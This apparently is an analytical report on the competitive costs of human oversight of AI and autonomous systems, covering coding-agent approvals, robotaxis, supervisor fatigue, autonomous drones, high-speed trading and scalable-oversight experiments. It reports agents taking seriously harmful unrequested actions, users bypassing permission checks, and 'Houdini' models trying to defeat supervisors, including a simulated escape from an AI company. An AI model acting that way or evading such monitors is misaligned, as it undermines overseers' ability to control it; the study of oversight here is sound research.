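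*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) includes AI working alone. Giving an expert AI help saved an estimated 0.21 hours per task, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Replacing the assisted expert with an AI system saved another 0.58 hours, or 84 percent of the remaining time, so the assisted expert took about six times as long as the AI. But the expert was doing the work with AI help, which can take much longer than checking finished work.

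### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers were among the first workers to supervise AI agents in large numbers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

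By August 2026, users who review each action themselves were approving 97 percent of requests for permission, although they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented to them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The 13.6 percent figure comes from this test. The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

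An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. This report counts the computing for such a check as part of the alignment tax, and Anthropic considered it cheap enough to stop charging those users for it. Willison agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 percent of the commands still got through.

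The testers knew someone was evaluating them and were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer who was. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. However, its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

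Anthropic also gives a figure for output, which is closer to what the selection argument depends on. Business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). If auto mode caused the whole difference, requiring a person to approve every action would reduce output by a fifth. The true figure is probably smaller, because keen and productive programmers may have adopted auto mode first. Pull requests also don't measure revenue. At some of these companies engineers still review the finished code, so those companies have moved human supervision to a later stage without giving it up.

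Many users switched off permission checks without waiting for a safer alternative. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no checks at all, and Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode partly because repeated permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks. This supports the claim that people can choose to give up oversight before any careful firm has failed, but it isn't evidence that firms which kept manual approval lost customers.

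People could save most of the cost of approvals by requiring them only for irreversible actions. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 25 cents per approval, checking 10,000 actions would cost $2,500, while checking only the irreversible ones would cost $20. The 0.8 percent figure relies on Claude's classification of the actions, some of which may have been simulations. About 73 percent of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, though Anthropic couldn't tell how closely anyone was looking.

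### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis come closer to using people only when necessary. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars. The ratio would be somewhat lower if some of the fleet was parked. The assistants respond to requests for help from the cars, whose software can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

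Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used less than two minutes of an assistant's time on average. At an assumed $30 an hour, that time costs about 88 cents. A human driver costs far more. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that the driver can account for more than half of a conventional taxi's total cost. On a trip that costs $20 to provide, the driver could therefore cost more than $10.

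A company that had to keep a person in every car would thus have a very large penalty, while one that keeps people available by radio has a penalty of at most about 4 percent on a $20 trip. The 4 percent figure is an overestimate if cars without remote help would get stuck and block traffic. Besides remote assistants, driverless fleets need people to clean, repair and retrieve cars. A model Salvador describes predicts 57 to 76 percent fewer frontline jobs than in conventional taxi services.

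Services with human drivers haven't yet lost this market to robotaxis, even with a penalty of half a firm's costs. Robotaxi rides were still more expensive than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China when Salvador wrote in August 2026, because the cars need costly equipment, extra maintenance and control centers. A company gains an advantage by removing the driver only if it spends less on the replacement than it saves in wages.

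The staffing ratio is also weak evidence of how much the cars depend on people. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often their assistants step in. The report also describes a Waymo car that acted on wrong information from an assistant and illegally passed a stopped school bus.

### When supervision wears down the supervisor

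The figures for coding agents and taxis measure what firms spend on supervision now. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of supervision gradually stops working. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can study them, so its supervisor begins to approve them out of habit. Because the agent does the work, the supervisor also gets less practice at it and follows the details less closely. When something goes wrong, the supervisor no longer understands the situation well enough to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983.

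Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers train AI systems partly on people's reactions, and a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favor confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make later supervisors even less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but haven't measured it.

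The evidence for fatigue is fairly good. Anthropic's testers caught less than a third as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a slower change among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in later ones, while the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Some of this may be because the code improved or the reviewers learned what to ignore. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval can also come from pressure to deliver, so it isn't good evidence of growing trust.

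Supervisors may not notice that their checks are failing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 people who missed silent defects were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. If a firm had asked them whether its oversight was working, they would have reassured it.

The claim that supervisors lose their skills for good is harder to assess. Much of the support for it comes from other kinds of automation, people's own reports and early laboratory studies. The more frequent interruptions by experienced Claude Code users and the 39 percent rejection rate for plans count somewhat against it, since both suggest that people still pay attention when they have a real decision to make. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than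 following a long series of actions as an agent takes them.

Their remedies include regular breaks, rotation between jobs, practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. All of these cost money. Suppose a programmer needs two minutes rather than ten seconds to check a coding agent's command properly, and spends a quarter of paid time on breaks and practice. The check then costs $4 instead of 25 cents. A study that recorded only what firms pay for quick approvals would understate the cost of a proper check by a factor of 16.

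Applying the $4 check to every command would not be worthwhile, since each check would prevent at most 10 cents of damage on average. But suppose all the dangerous commands are among the 0.8 percent that can't be undone, and the firm can identify that group. One in 80 of those commands is then dangerous. If the programmer catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones, each check prevents an expected $10 of damage, more than its $4 cost. Checking only this group would be both cheaper and more effective than approving every command by reflex. Averaged over all commands, it would cost 3.2 cents and prevent 8 cents of damage, while reflexive approval would cost 25 cents and prevent 1.4 cents.

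Laws that require human oversight could push firms toward real checks or toward mere signatures. The European Union's AI Act expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to watch for anomalies, avoid trusting the system too much, and override it when necessary. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at every decision. If regulators accept a signature as proof of oversight, careful firms will have to pay for real checks while their rivals pay only for signatures. If regulators test supervisors with planted errors, the rivals will have to pay for real checks too, and much of the careful firms' disadvantage will disappear.

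## Where humans cannot keep pace: combat and high-speed trading

In combat and high-speed trading, an opportunity may be gone after the ten seconds a human takes to approve an action, whereas a programmer's command usually works just as well after that delay. People cite combat and trading most often as proof of a large autonomy premium, and in parts of both the premium is very large.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

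Many of the drones that Ukraine and Russia fire at each other are small, explosive aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Ukrainian developers have added software that steers the drone for the last part of the flight. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. In one brigade's early results, the share of drones that hit their targets rose from 20 to 80 percent, according to the Kyiv Independent.

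At a 20 percent hit rate, an army uses five drones for every hit, and at 80 percent it uses 1.25. The software is therefore worth buying if it less than quadruples the price of a drone. An army that refused to use it would have drones a quarter as effective as its enemy's. Under Lanchester's square law, it would need twice as many drones to match its enemy.

The brigade's figures come from Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes the software. They are preliminary, and some of the improvement may come from better crews or easier targets. But the figures roughly match the CSIS estimate, and crews and targets alone are unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

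The gain for a whole army is smaller than the gain for one drone. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 10,000 of Ukraine's drones, or 0.5 percent, had AI guidance, and that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have it. The article said this would easily increase killing power twelvefold. However, its figures imply about two million drones both before and after the change. If half of them become three or four times as likely to hit and the rest stay the same, the army gets 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

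### Why jamming matters more than reaction time

The software helps mainly because a pilot's radio link tends to fail near the target. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so the strength of a jammer's signal at the drone, relative to the pilot's, is

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2,$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. Suppose both have the same power, the pilot is 10 kilometers away, and the jammer sits on the vehicle under attack. When the drone is 1 kilometer from the vehicle, the jamming is 100 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 100 meters it is 10,000 times as strong. Hills and trees may also block the signal as the drone descends.

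Human reaction time is a much smaller disadvantage. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 7 meters in the quarter of a second a pilot needs to react, and a practiced pilot allows for that. CSIS reports that software once recognized targets from 300 meters away and now does so from an average of 1 kilometer in combat. At 100 kilometers an hour, the longer range gives a pilot with a working link 36 seconds to approve the target, up from 11.

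Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fiber, which radio jammers can't affect. The pilot stays in control until impact, although the spool adds weight and limits the range. These drones still depend on human reaction time, so their use suggests that reaction time isn't the main problem.

### Steering, choosing and commanding

A pilot who uses final guidance still selects the target and locks the software onto it. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that automated narrow tasks, such as locking onto a target or navigating without GPS. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine.

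Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By July 2026, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, was describing attacks on Russian supply convoys by semi-autonomous drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometers, and judged that these drones had begun to shift the initiative toward Ukraine. But according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones that strike independently have appeared only in select instances.

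An army can therefore have a person choose every target and still get most of the measured improvement. But it loses the ability to call off the attack in the last seconds, for instance if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

The further gain from letting the drone choose its own target depends on how often the link fails before the pilot can lock onto one. Suppose this happens on 30 percent of flights, and a drone hits 80 percent of the time once it has a target. An army that insists on human choice gets hits on 56 percent of flights, compared with 80 percent for an enemy that doesn't, which is a penalty of 30 percent. If half of the targets the enemy's drones chose for themselves were worthless, such as decoys or wrecks, the enemy's figure would fall to 68 percent and the penalty to 18 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because the published hit rates don't measure how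 often links fail this early, but in both cases the penalty is much smaller than the 75 percent penalty for giving up final guidance.

Full autonomy could also let one person launch many drones, and Azhnyuk hopes it will multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100". That would also require far more drones. If each drone flies only once, Ukraine would need 200 million a year, up from two million.

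Command decisions, such as whether to attack a city or cross a border, usually take hours or days, so requiring a person's approval adds little delay. The hit rates provide no evidence about whether an army would gain by automating those decisions.

### Friendly fire and unwanted wars

Reaction time matters most in air defense. If radar detects a missile 30 kilometers away and the missile travels 1 kilometer a second, the battery has 30 seconds to respond. A salvo may leave no time to consider each missile. Armies have therefore automated much of this work for decades.

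During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto him. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its crews were trained to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

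The task force also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, so a system that mistook one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile would produce four or five false targets for each real one. The Patriots were far more accurate than that, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft.

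The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but accepted the system's mistaken classification, so the incident isn't a simple argument for human approval. A person with only a few seconds and no independent information adds little protection. A rule about when the battery may fire automatically, or a reliable way for friendly aircraft to identify themselves, might be more useful.

Mistakes can also start or widen a war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One game is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but a state can work out how low the risk must be for autonomy to remain worthwhile.

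Suppose a state expects to fight a war with probability $w$ each year. Autonomous weapons raise its chance of winning by $\Delta$, and winning rather than losing is worth $V$. They also add $\varepsilon$ to the yearly chance of a war nobody wanted, which would cost the state $K$. It gains from them only if

$$w\,\Delta\,V > \varepsilon K.$$

Removing a 10 percent penalty raises the chance of winning from 41 to 50 percent at the decisiveness Hwang estimated for World War II engagements. If the chance of war is 1 percent a year, and an unwanted war would be as bad as losing one, the break-even value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.09 percentage points, or about one unwanted war every 1,100 years. Above that rate, the weapons do more harm than good. A war between nuclear powers could do far more harm than either side could gain by winning. If an unwanted war were ten times as bad, the limit would be one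 every 11,000 years.

For Ukraine, which is already at war, $w$ is 1 and there is much less peace to lose. Its army has good reason to accept weapons whose risks would outweigh their benefits for two great powers at peace, so its hit rates are a poor guide to what those powers should do. Governments might still misjudge the risk, and a reckless state that got lucky would keep its battlefield advantage.

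### Rules and plans in late 2026

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks are held under a convention that 128 countries have ratified. It operates by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News quotes the Brazilian ambassador's complaint that technology is "moving faster than diplomacy".

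The selection argument depends on careful competitors losing before people can change the rules. People noticed the problem of autonomous weapons early and still have no treaty on them, which supports the view that rules change too slowly. It is less clear that careful states have lost anything in the meantime. The United States, for example, never required human approval of each attack.

The Pentagon is also preparing to use many more drones. An internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027, as the start date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters and rapidly build low-cost unmanned systems. It needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate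 existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Despite the command's name, its unmanned weapons may still have remote pilots, so the plan doesn't show how much human approval the Pentagon intends to give up.

### What Anthropic's refusal cost

One supplier, Anthropic, tried to insist on human involvement in weapons. In July 2025, it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not yet do it reliably.

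On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to an April order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems.

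Anthropic's finance chief told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defense work might be at risk, and that the government's actions could reduce revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Anthropic was asking the courts for relief, so it had a reason to emphasize the harm. In its later prospectus, it warned investors of possible "material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026) and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

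These losses have two causes. The loss of defense contracts is an ordinary competitive penalty, because a customer wanted something that Anthropic wouldn't sell. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The possible loss of billions comes mostly from the government's attempt to stop other customers from dealing with Anthropic. In August, the district court found that this attempt was unlawful retaliation but noted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked.

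But in September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent authorized uses (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Lawfare published Morse's article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

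The dispute gives little evidence of how much autonomous weapons would have helped the Pentagon. Amodei said in February, in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, that to the company's knowledge the two exceptions had not held back military use of its models. The Pentagon's supporters focus on control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A military could reasonably object to that uncertainty even if it never planned to use the forbidden function.

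The refusal also hasn't driven Anthropic out of business. Eight months into the dispute, it filed for an initial public offering that PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described as potentially the largest in history. By the end of its first day of trading in November, investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. A one-time loss of $5 billion would be about 0.3 percent of that. A company that sold only to the military could not have survived the same refusal so easily.

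### Races measured in microseconds

When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers to trade at the old price may briefly remain on another. Fast traders try to accept those offers while the firms that made them try to cancel. The first message to reach the exchange wins. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied these races using London Stock Exchange records that show who lost, because they include failed attempts as well as completed trades.

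Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, had about one race between traders per minute. These races accounted for about 20 percent of trading volume and most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes about 200,000 microseconds to react to a signal, which is 20,000 to 40,000 times as long.

Hiring more people wouldn't help. With one race a minute in each of 100 shares, an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours has about 51,000 races a day. If each approval took ten seconds, seventeen people could approve one order in every race. A large firm could afford this, but its orders would all take about a million times too long to arrive. It would also lose money because rivals would accept its outdated offers before anyone could approve cancelling them. The autonomy premium in this business is therefore all of its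 earnings.

The total prize is modest. An average race is worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). Races in stock markets worldwide are worth an estimated $5 billion or so a year. *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, by the trading firm Lime, gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race may last, and $6.5 billion for 2020's larger trading volume. The London records cover nine weeks in 2015, so today's races may well be shorter.

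Even here, people keep a different kind of control. They choose the strategy and set limits in advance on order size, price, the firm's total position and its losses. Software checks each order against these limits, and people can shut the system down. In the United States, a 2010 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires brokers to apply such automatic checks before orders reach the market.

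Suppose an automated check of each order against preset limits takes one microsecond. A firm that ran the check alone would lose many close races to trade first, but if every firm has to run it, none falls behind the others. The competitive penalty for this kind of oversight can therefore be close to zero, whereas a firm that needed a person to approve each order could not compete at all. The limits don't prevent every mistake, but they cap the damage from each one if they are set sensibly.

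### From a single task to a war or an economy

A penalty's effect on a war depends on how much of an army's strength is subject to it. Suppose drones provide half of each side's fighting strength. If one side forbids final guidance and its drones become 75 percent less effective, its total strength falls by 37.5 percent. At Hwang's decisiveness of 3.42, its chance of winning an engagement falls to 17 percent. If it instead allows final guidance but requires a person to choose every target, the 30 percent penalty from the earlier example reduces its total strength by 15 percent and its chance of winning to 36 percent. Final guidance is therefore nearly essential for an army that faces heavy jamming. Requiring a person to choose targets is a serious handicap in this example, but more drones or better radio links could offset it.

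A whole war also depends on factories, allies, leadership and the willingness to continue. Hegseth's team for setting up the new command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

The trading result extends even less to the whole economy. Five billion dollars is less than 0.005 percent of annual world output, and most of it is money that some traders take from others. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act as a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or $5 for every $100,000, and that markets designed to eliminate them would reduce the cost of liquidity, which is what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. A country that slowed its stock exchange could therefore make its investors slightly richer.

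Slow investors can survive alongside fast ones. A pension fund that replaced its entire portfolio every year would pay the tax on both the sales and the purchases, which would come to at most about 0.01 percent of its wealth. Its annual growth rate would be about 0.0001 lower than that of a fund that avoided the tax, a gap that would barely reduce its share over a thousand years.

A large premium would extend to the rest of the economy only if many more transactions worked like these races, where whoever acts first takes the whole prize before a person can respond. Some already do, such as the freight broker's two-second loads. But most production still takes time because things must be built, grown, shipped or tested. If human approval adds a day to a year-long construction project, the project takes about 0.3 percent longer.

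## Whether the penalty grows or shrinks as AI improves

If better machines cut a construction project from a year to ten days, a human approval that still takes a day would make the project 10 percent longer instead of 0.3 percent. But better AI can also need fewer checks, because it makes fewer mistakes. The alignment tax, the human-oversight cost and the autonomy premium may therefore move in different directions.

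### A check that never gets faster

Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes. An AI system does it instead, a person then spends 5 minutes checking the result, and the system can't start the next task until the check is done. If the AI works at human speed, each task takes 105 minutes instead of 100, and the firm produces about 5 percent less than a rival that skips the check. At ten times human speed, each task takes 15 minutes instead of 10, and the firm produces 33 percent less. At a hundred times human speed, each task takes 6 minutes instead of 1, and the firm produces 83 percent less.

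If the AI is $v$ times as fast as a person, the check takes a share $c$ of the task's original time, and the firm checks a fraction $f$ of its tasks, the loss is

$$\frac{fcv}{1+fcv}.$$

| Speed of the AI | Loss if people check every task | Loss if they check 10% | Loss if they check 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (human speed) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 83% | 33% | 5% |
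| 1,000 | 98% | 83% | 33% |

A firm that checks everything cannot work more than 20 times as fast as people did, however fast its AI becomes. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, and The Decoder applies it to Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck. But a firm can keep the loss constant by checking a tenth as many tasks each time its AI becomes ten times as fast.

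### More reviewers or fewer checks

Firms can also hire more reviewers. At a hundred times human speed, the AI finishes a task every minute, so five people who each spend five minutes per check can review everything it produces. The firm loses no output, though each result arrives five minutes later. At $60 an hour, each check costs $5. If the computing for a task costs $20, the check adds 25 percent. If the computing cost falls to $1, the supervised firm pays $6 per task while its unsupervised rival pays $1. With enough reviewers, then, the penalty grows as AI gets cheaper and no longer depends on how fast it is.

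Eventually there aren't enough people to review everything AI produces. If a million people used to do the work and AI multiplies its volume by 20, checking it all would occupy a million people. Volume can grow that much quite quickly. *The Next Web* reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, processed about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and was processing them at a rate of 14 billion a year by mid-2026.

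Extra reviewers also don't help when each task depends on the result of the last, as it often does in research. A laboratory could let its AI continue while someone checks the previous step, and throw away the later work if the check fails. This wastes little work if checks rarely fail, but it's only safe for steps the laboratory can undo.

In practice, people seem to have kept up by reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes. These figures imply that total comments per contributor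 rose by 2 to 30 percent while the amount of code nearly tripled. The estimate is rough because it combines a median with pooled rates, and comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Throughout the period, someone other than the author still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without signs of AI use, not counting those from accounts that submit changes in bulk, but these reviews apparently became less thorough.

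Less thorough checks cost less, so a firm's spending on oversight can fall while the danger rises. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. If supervisors are worn down by the volume of work they have to review, their firm's competitive penalty may look small only because this gap is large.

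A laboratory can check less of its work more honestly by sampling at random. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to test whether they understand it. If a fraction $q$ of the work would fail an audit, $n$ random audits find at least one failure with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. That number is the same whether the laboratory produces a thousand pieces of work or a million, so the amount of auditing per piece falls as output grows.

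By the same reasoning, greater wealth makes oversight easier to afford if its cost stays fixed as a firm grows. A firm that spends $1 million a year on audits gives up 10 percent of its revenue if it earns $10 million, but only 0.1 percent if it earns $1 billion. A check that costs 5 percent of every task remains just as large a burden in percentage terms. The richer firm may be able to survive that cost, but a rival that has grown equally rich still gains the same percentage by avoiding it.

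Sampling can reveal widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single disaster. Auditors would have to examine about 4.6 million tasks to have a 99 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a million. The right-hand column of the table therefore describes safe oversight only if the firm can tell which 1 percent of tasks matter, just as it must be able to identify the riskiest actions to limit very expensive precautions to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what AI systems can do without extra authorization, so that people can concentrate on the decisions with the greatest potential impact.

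### When human judgment stops helping

A human check can also make results worse. The better the AI, the more likely it is that a person who overrules it is wrong. Suppose a supervisor corrects 80 percent of an AI's errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct results, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. When the AI errs 20 percent of the time, the supervisor corrects 16 results in every 100 and spoils four. When it errs 1 percent of the time, the supervisor corrects fewer than one and spoils about five. The supervisor does more good than harm only if the AI's error rate is above 5.9 percent. If an uncorrected error does a hundred times as much harm as a spoiled result, that threshold falls to about 0.06 percent. As AI improves, a human veto should therefore stay useful for much longer over actions that could be disastrous.

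Chess went through this change. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than a player's own strength. But chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled a top program was far more likely to worsen its move than improve it. People remained useful for perhaps ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue's win. Chess has a fixed goal, though, while a company's owners still have to decide what they want, however much their AI improves.

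In forecasting, people can stay useful even after AI matches them, because forecasters who make different mistakes can do better together. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_H$ be the typical size of the AI's and the person's errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. If neither is biased, giving the person's forecast some weight improves the result only when

$$\sigma_A > \rho\,\sigma_H.$$

If a person and an AI forecast equally accurately and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by 25 percent. At the same correlation, once the AI's typical error is half the person's, the person's forecast adds nothing. This happens sooner if people read the AI's forecast before making their own, since their errors will then be more like the AI's.

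In AI research, whether the penalty grows or shrinks depends on which part of the work people keep. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended research problems for 24 experts and 20 AI models. The experts and models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem. A laboratory that insisted on having people choose every experiment would therefore get results 57 percent more slowly (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 77 percent). This autonomy premium may be growing fast, because the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

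However, Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the models' final results, which has doubled relative to the experts' every 14.6 months since 2023. They also chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified answers. They did not let the experts use AI to design experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who approve an AI's plans. If an experiment runs for two hours, a five-minute approval beforehand adds only about 4 percent to the time. The approver's wages could matter more than the delay. Opus 5.5's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts', so a check that cost 5 percent as much as an expert's run would make the AI's work two and a half times as expensive.

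OpenAI's research still needs a lot of human help. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. The agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

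At these failure rates, a rival that removed people from long research tasks would probably lose more than it gained. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people still set the company's research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to deploy a system. Those decisions are few and important, so keeping people in charge of them should carry only a small competitive penalty, even if agents take over everything else.

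People may keep making the decisions but lose the knowledge to make them well. At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

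### Using AI to supervise stronger AI

An AI checker avoids the bottleneck because it can speed up along with the system it checks. If checking takes 5 percent as long as the work, the penalty is about 5 percent at any speed. Anthropic already runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes to its code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Using an AI checker moves the penalty from human oversight to the alignment tax, but the checker also has to catch problems in a system that may be more capable than it is.

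Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success depends on that difference. They had language models play games between a supervisor, the "Guard", and an opponent, the "Houdini", that tries to defeat supervision. Each model received a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

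$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one time in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how each rating rises with a model's general ability, and used the results to predict how often a trusted model could successfully supervise one 400 points more capable. The predicted success rate was 13.5 percent in Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden traitor. It was 10.0 percent for finding deliberate faults in code, 9.4 percent for a simulated escape from an AI company, and 51.7 percent for judging a debate between two AI systems, though a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

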